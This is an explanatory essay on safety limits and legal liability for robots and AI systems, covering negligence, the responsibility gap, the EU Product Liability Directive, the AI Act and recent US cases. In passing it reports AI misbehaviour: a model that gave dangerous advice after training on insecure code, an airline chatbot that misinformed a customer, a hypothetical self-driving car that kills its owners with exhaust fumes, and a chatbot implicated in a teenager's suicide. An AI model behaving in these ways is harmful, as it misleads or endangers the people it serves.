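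Research on cars has since measured how quickly drivers take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis cited in the review found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

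The overall average is a poor basis for a safety limit because some drivers take much longer than the rest. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds, during which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels about 230 metres. Some of the studies in the review found seven seconds too short, but drivers may treat very early warnings as false alarms.

Danger can also continue after a person takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The drivers were supervising systems that steer and control speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to a possible collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, that time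 reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

This means that an automatic braking system should keep working while the driver takes over. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. Many probably took over because a gap was already closing, and nobody knows what the system would have done if they hadn't.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, she thought the response had to be automatic, and that nobody should build the system if an automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The cleaning robot needs automatic brakes as well as the night porter's red button, because someone may step out from behind a pillar too suddenly for the porter to react.

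### What tighter limits cost

A cautious limit can make a machine much less useful. Nesti and colleagues kept their rover's side zones small because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. In a simplex design, a weak simple backup controller restricts even an excellent complex one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller can operate only in conditions from which the simple one is certain to recover.

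In speed and separation monitoring, a larger protective zone lets a robot move faster, but people walk into it more often and stop the robot. Bajrami and colleagues used cameras in two factories to record where people walked, then calculated which zone would minimize lost time. In one case, they proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two sites, though confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing all the data.

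The same choice applies to the cleaning robot. At 1.5 metres per second, it must stop whenever someone is within about three metres, which could keep it out of an aisle between occupied desks all evening. At half that speed, it needs only about half the distance. If the faster robot would wait for more than half the evening and the slower one would hardly ever stop, the slower one will finish first. The designer can't tell which speed is better without knowing how many people stay late, which the office manager can count.

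## Who is responsible for behaviour that nobody foresaw?

Suppose the office manager counts the people who stay late and picks the slower speed for the cleaning robot. But one evening the robot drags a cable out from under a desk and leaves it across the corridor, where a visitor trips and breaks her wrist. Neither the manager nor the designer had thought of this. Whether either of them has to pay depends partly on how the law treats harm that nobody foresaw.

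### The kind of harm

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. A court considers foreseeability when it decides whether the defendant was careless, because a reasonable person guards only against risks she could have expected. It considers foreseeability again when it decides which consequences a careless defendant must pay for, an issue that American lawyers call proximate cause. The standard is what a reasonable person would have expected, so it is no defence that the manager never thought about cables.

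In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test for carelessness as an inequality. A defendant is careless if she omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. With made-up numbers, suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone will trip over an object the robot has moved, and that an average injury costs £30,000. The expected loss is £600 a year. If either precaution would prevent all such accidents, the manager would be careless not to spend £100 a year on cable covers, but she need not pay an attendant £10,000 a year to follow the robot. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but P is a rate that the manager can estimate.

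When courts decide which consequences a defendant must pay for, they usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords case, workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that nobody would have expected, which badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The boy won because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

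An American case from 1954, *Foster v. Preston Mill*, went the other way. Blasting had frightened the mothers on a mink farm, and they killed their young. In Washington State, people who use explosives must pay for the damage even if they have been careful. But the court refused to compensate the farmer, because the mink's nervousness was not among the risks that make blasting dangerous, which are flying debris and shaking ground.

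Courts have no fixed rule for how broadly to describe a kind of harm, and the outcome of a case can depend on the description. The visitor's lawyer will describe the harm broadly, as someone tripping over an object in a corridor, which is a hazard that every cleaning company knows. The designer's lawyer will use the narrower description that a robot rearranged the wiring, because that sounds like something nobody could have foreseen.

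### A car in a closed garage

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks robots will strain this test. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) argues that emergent behaviour will leave some victims with nobody to hold responsible, because no one intended or could have expected what the machine did. Calo uses the term "emergence" instead of "autonomy" because he sees little to gain from pretending that today's robots have intentions.

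Calo's best-known example appears in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*. A self-driving hybrid car learns for itself that it runs most efficiently when it starts each day with a full battery. One night its owners forget to plug it in. The car runs its petrol engine to charge the battery, and the fumes in the closed garage kill the family. He argues that the manufacturer may escape liability, because the law requires the injury to be foreseeable.

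The car's action is surprising, but the kind of harm is not, because people have known for about a century that an engine running in a closed garage can kill. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported more than two dozen such deaths since 2006 involving keyless cars, whose drivers had often walked away thinking the engine was off. An engineer who lets software start an engine with nobody present has good reason to ask where the car might be parked, and could bar the software from starting it in an enclosed space.

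This is easy to say after reading how the story ends. Judges and juries also learn of an accident before they decide whether anyone could have foreseen it, so hindsight may make them too hard on designers. A fairer test would be to give engineers a list of what the car can do, without the story, and see whether they name carbon monoxide as a hazard. They probably would, because the list would include running the engine unattended.

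Calo has a stronger case when several systems interact. He mentions software that listed a book for millions of dollars, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped send share prices plunging within minutes. But once such an accident is widely known, people can foresee others of the same kind. This doesn't help the first victim, but it means that unforeseeable kinds of harm are probably rare.

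Calo also describes a problem of proof. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits a passer-by, courts may infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). To rely on this doctrine, the victim must usually show that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. A hospital patient hurt during treatment involving several robots may be unable to show this. The visitor with the broken wrist may have the same difficulty if the designer updates the robot overnight, the manager sets its schedule and the porter can override both. The manager should therefore find out who can change what before the robot starts work, and keep a record of the changes.

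### Dividing responsibility among people

Calo treats emergence as an essential quality of robots. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, admired Calo's article, but in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) he doubts that technologies have essential qualities apart from how people use them. In 1991, anonymity and the irrelevance of borders might have seemed essential to the internet, but by 1999 it was clear that states could control much of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had thought. In Balkin's view, lawyers care about unpredictable machines only because existing law has no easy way to deal with the injuries they cause.

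The problem of emergence then becomes how to divide responsibility among people. Balkin lists the owner, the operator, the retailer, the designers of the hardware and operating system, and the programmers. It is foreseeable that a new technology will injure someone at some point, but each of these people may have had little reason to expect a particular injury at the time it happened. Software makes responsibility harder to divide because many people write it in layers, others modify it, and updates continue after the sale.

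Waymo's recalls partly support Balkin. The cars behaved in ways the company did not expect, but it was clear who was responsible because Waymo fills every role itself. Balkin's account does not resolve the legal difficulty Calo raises, though. Even a sole defendant can argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable, and if the court agrees, the victim gets no compensation.

Balkin also predicts that people will be opportunistic, stressing emergence when their machine does harm and playing it down when it produces something they want to own. Air Canada tried something similar after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. A company with a chatbot on its helpline should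 assume that it will be held responsible for what the model tells customers, and so has reason to measure how often the model is wrong about refunds.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a moral problem as well as a legal one. We hold people responsible for what a machine does if they know enough to predict its behaviour and can control it. A designer who writes every rule meets these conditions. When a machine changes its own rules as it works, its designer and operator can no longer predict or control it well enough, so it would be unjust to blame them. We cannot sensibly blame the machine either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

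The argument depends on how much a person must be able to predict to be responsible. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking cannot predict whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone, but nobody would excuse him for that, because he could foresee the kind of harm. Matthias's responsibility gap is therefore narrower than it looks, and covers only cases where reasonable enquiries would have given a person no idea of the kind of harm or how likely it was.

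One answer to the remaining cases is strict liability, which makes somebody pay without proof of carelessness. The victim gets compensation, and whoever pays can insure against the cost if the insurer can estimate how often accidents happen. However, Calo notes that even strict liability usually requires a foreseeable kind of harm, which is why the mink farmer lost his case. Balkin warns that strict liability may stifle innovation in a young industry and may be unsuitable for criminal law. It also does not solve Matthias's moral problem, since a company can pay without having done anything wrong.

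Another answer is to blame people for what they failed to find out. If a designer could have discovered a fault with a reasonable test, she is responsible for not running the test, even though she didn't foresee the fault. This covers many surprises that look obvious in retrospect, such as the failure of an email agent that nobody had tried on a full-sized inbox, but not faults too rare for a careful tester to find. Monitoring matters more for those rare faults, because they are no longer unforeseen after the first incident. Calo mentions the comparison with a dog owner, who may be responsible for the dog's second bite even if the first surprised him.

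A harsher answer is that deploying an unpredictable machine is itself wrong. Calo suggests that lawmakers might create a minor offence of deploying a technology physically capable of a specific harm, if that harm then happens. This could cover almost any robot, including one that makes people safer. If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, it is hard to blame a company for running them merely because it knows that some will crash. Blame is more convincing when the deployer failed to take an easy step that would have limited the harm, such as withholding a permission.

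### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still govern earlier products, so two identical robots that arrive a few days apart may fall under different laws. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU (2024) text, the old rules left the meaning of "product" uncertain for new technologies such as AI, and injured people had trouble gathering evidence.

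A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. If the cleaning robot has taught itself to pull cables aside, its maker can't attribute that learning to someone else.

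The maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the directive, a maker has control if it can supply updates, as most makers of learning robots can.

Foreseeability also matters in a defence for undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or while it was under the manufacturer's control. "Objective" means that the manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. The robot's designer may never have thought of low sun on a waxed floor, but engineers know that glare can blind an optical sensor, so the defence would probably fail.

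Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code led a model to give dangerous advice on other subjects, is a harder case. A developer who had sold such a model before Betley and colleagues published their results could argue that scientists didn't yet know of the effect. A claimant could reply that anyone could have discovered it by asking the model a few unrelated questions. Under the directive's wording, the defence depends on whether people could have discovered the defect, which seems to favour the claimant, but courts have yet to decide such a case under the new rules. A developer who trained a similar model today could hardly use the defence.

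EU countries may also remove the defence. They can keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and can add new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. The same undiscoverable defect could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

The directive also eases the problems of proof and of many hands. If the claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant may then try to disprove it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to share the cost.

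In the cable accident, the visitor could therefore sue the robot's maker, which could not reduce her compensation by blaming the office for the loose cable. The office manager is not normally liable under the directive, but the law treats her firm as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot without the maker's consent and puts it back into service. A modification may count as substantial if it raises the risk and changes the robot's purpose or performance in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment. The manager has reason to ask what that assessment covered before she has anyone fit a taller water tank or retrain the policy for staircases.

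The manager also needs to know that the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data that people use only for work. It covers a visitor's own laptop, for example, but not the office's soaked carpet. It also excludes a customer's purely financial loss after a wrong answer from the helpline. For the excluded losses she has to rely on contracts, insurance and national law, so she should find out how often the robot spills before she signs anything.

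National law also still governs claims that a deployer was careless. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

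### What the AI Act asks of deployers

The AI Act tries to prevent harm instead of compensating for it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers of "high-risk" systems must do. Nearly every duty requires them to learn something before they switch the system on:

| Duty | What the deployer needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Which conditions the instructions cover, and whether the site meets them |
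| Assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system | Whether those people could notice a fault and act in time |
| Make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative | How their own cases differ from those the system was built for |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents | What normal operation looks like, and what would count as a warning |
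| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | What the system records, and who holds the records |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using it at work | Whose work it will affect |

The provider learns from the reports some of what only the deployer knows about the site, but not until the system is in use. Some deployers must also assess how the system affects people's fundamental rights. According to VDE, a German engineering association, these deployers include public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about customers.

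None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

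Neither the cleaning robot nor the helpline is likely to fall under Article 26, even in 2028. The amendment moved machinery, which includes most cleaning robots, to a list of products that the Act leaves largely to their own safety laws. An ordinary customer helpline isn't among the uses in Annex III. Deployers of either system can still use the duties in Article 26 as a guide, since a court might ask what a reasonable deployer would have checked.

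Some rules already apply. Deployers must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amendment says they need not guarantee any particular level. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. The provider has to know whether ordinary users could get such material repeatedly, which it can find out by trying, but it doesn't have to predict any particular image. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to generate such material.

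### Foreseeability in American courts

Two recent American cases depended partly on what a company should have expected. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver of a Tesla in Florida had switched on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and was looking for a phone he had dropped. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed the driver, who had kept his foot on the accelerator.

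In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The unexpected behaviour was largely the driver's, but companies can study drivers too. A deployer has reason to find out how people misuse a system and whether the system will run outside its operational design domain.

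In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. These included negligence, because she had alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk of harm. She did not have to show that anyone could have predicted what the chatbot would write to her son.

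The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design. This was significant because Calo had noted in 2015 that American product liability law generally covered only tangible things. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the death was foreseeable. A company that offers the public a chatbot now has good reason to test how it answers a distressed teenager, even if the chatbot is only meant to help customers with cleaning robots.
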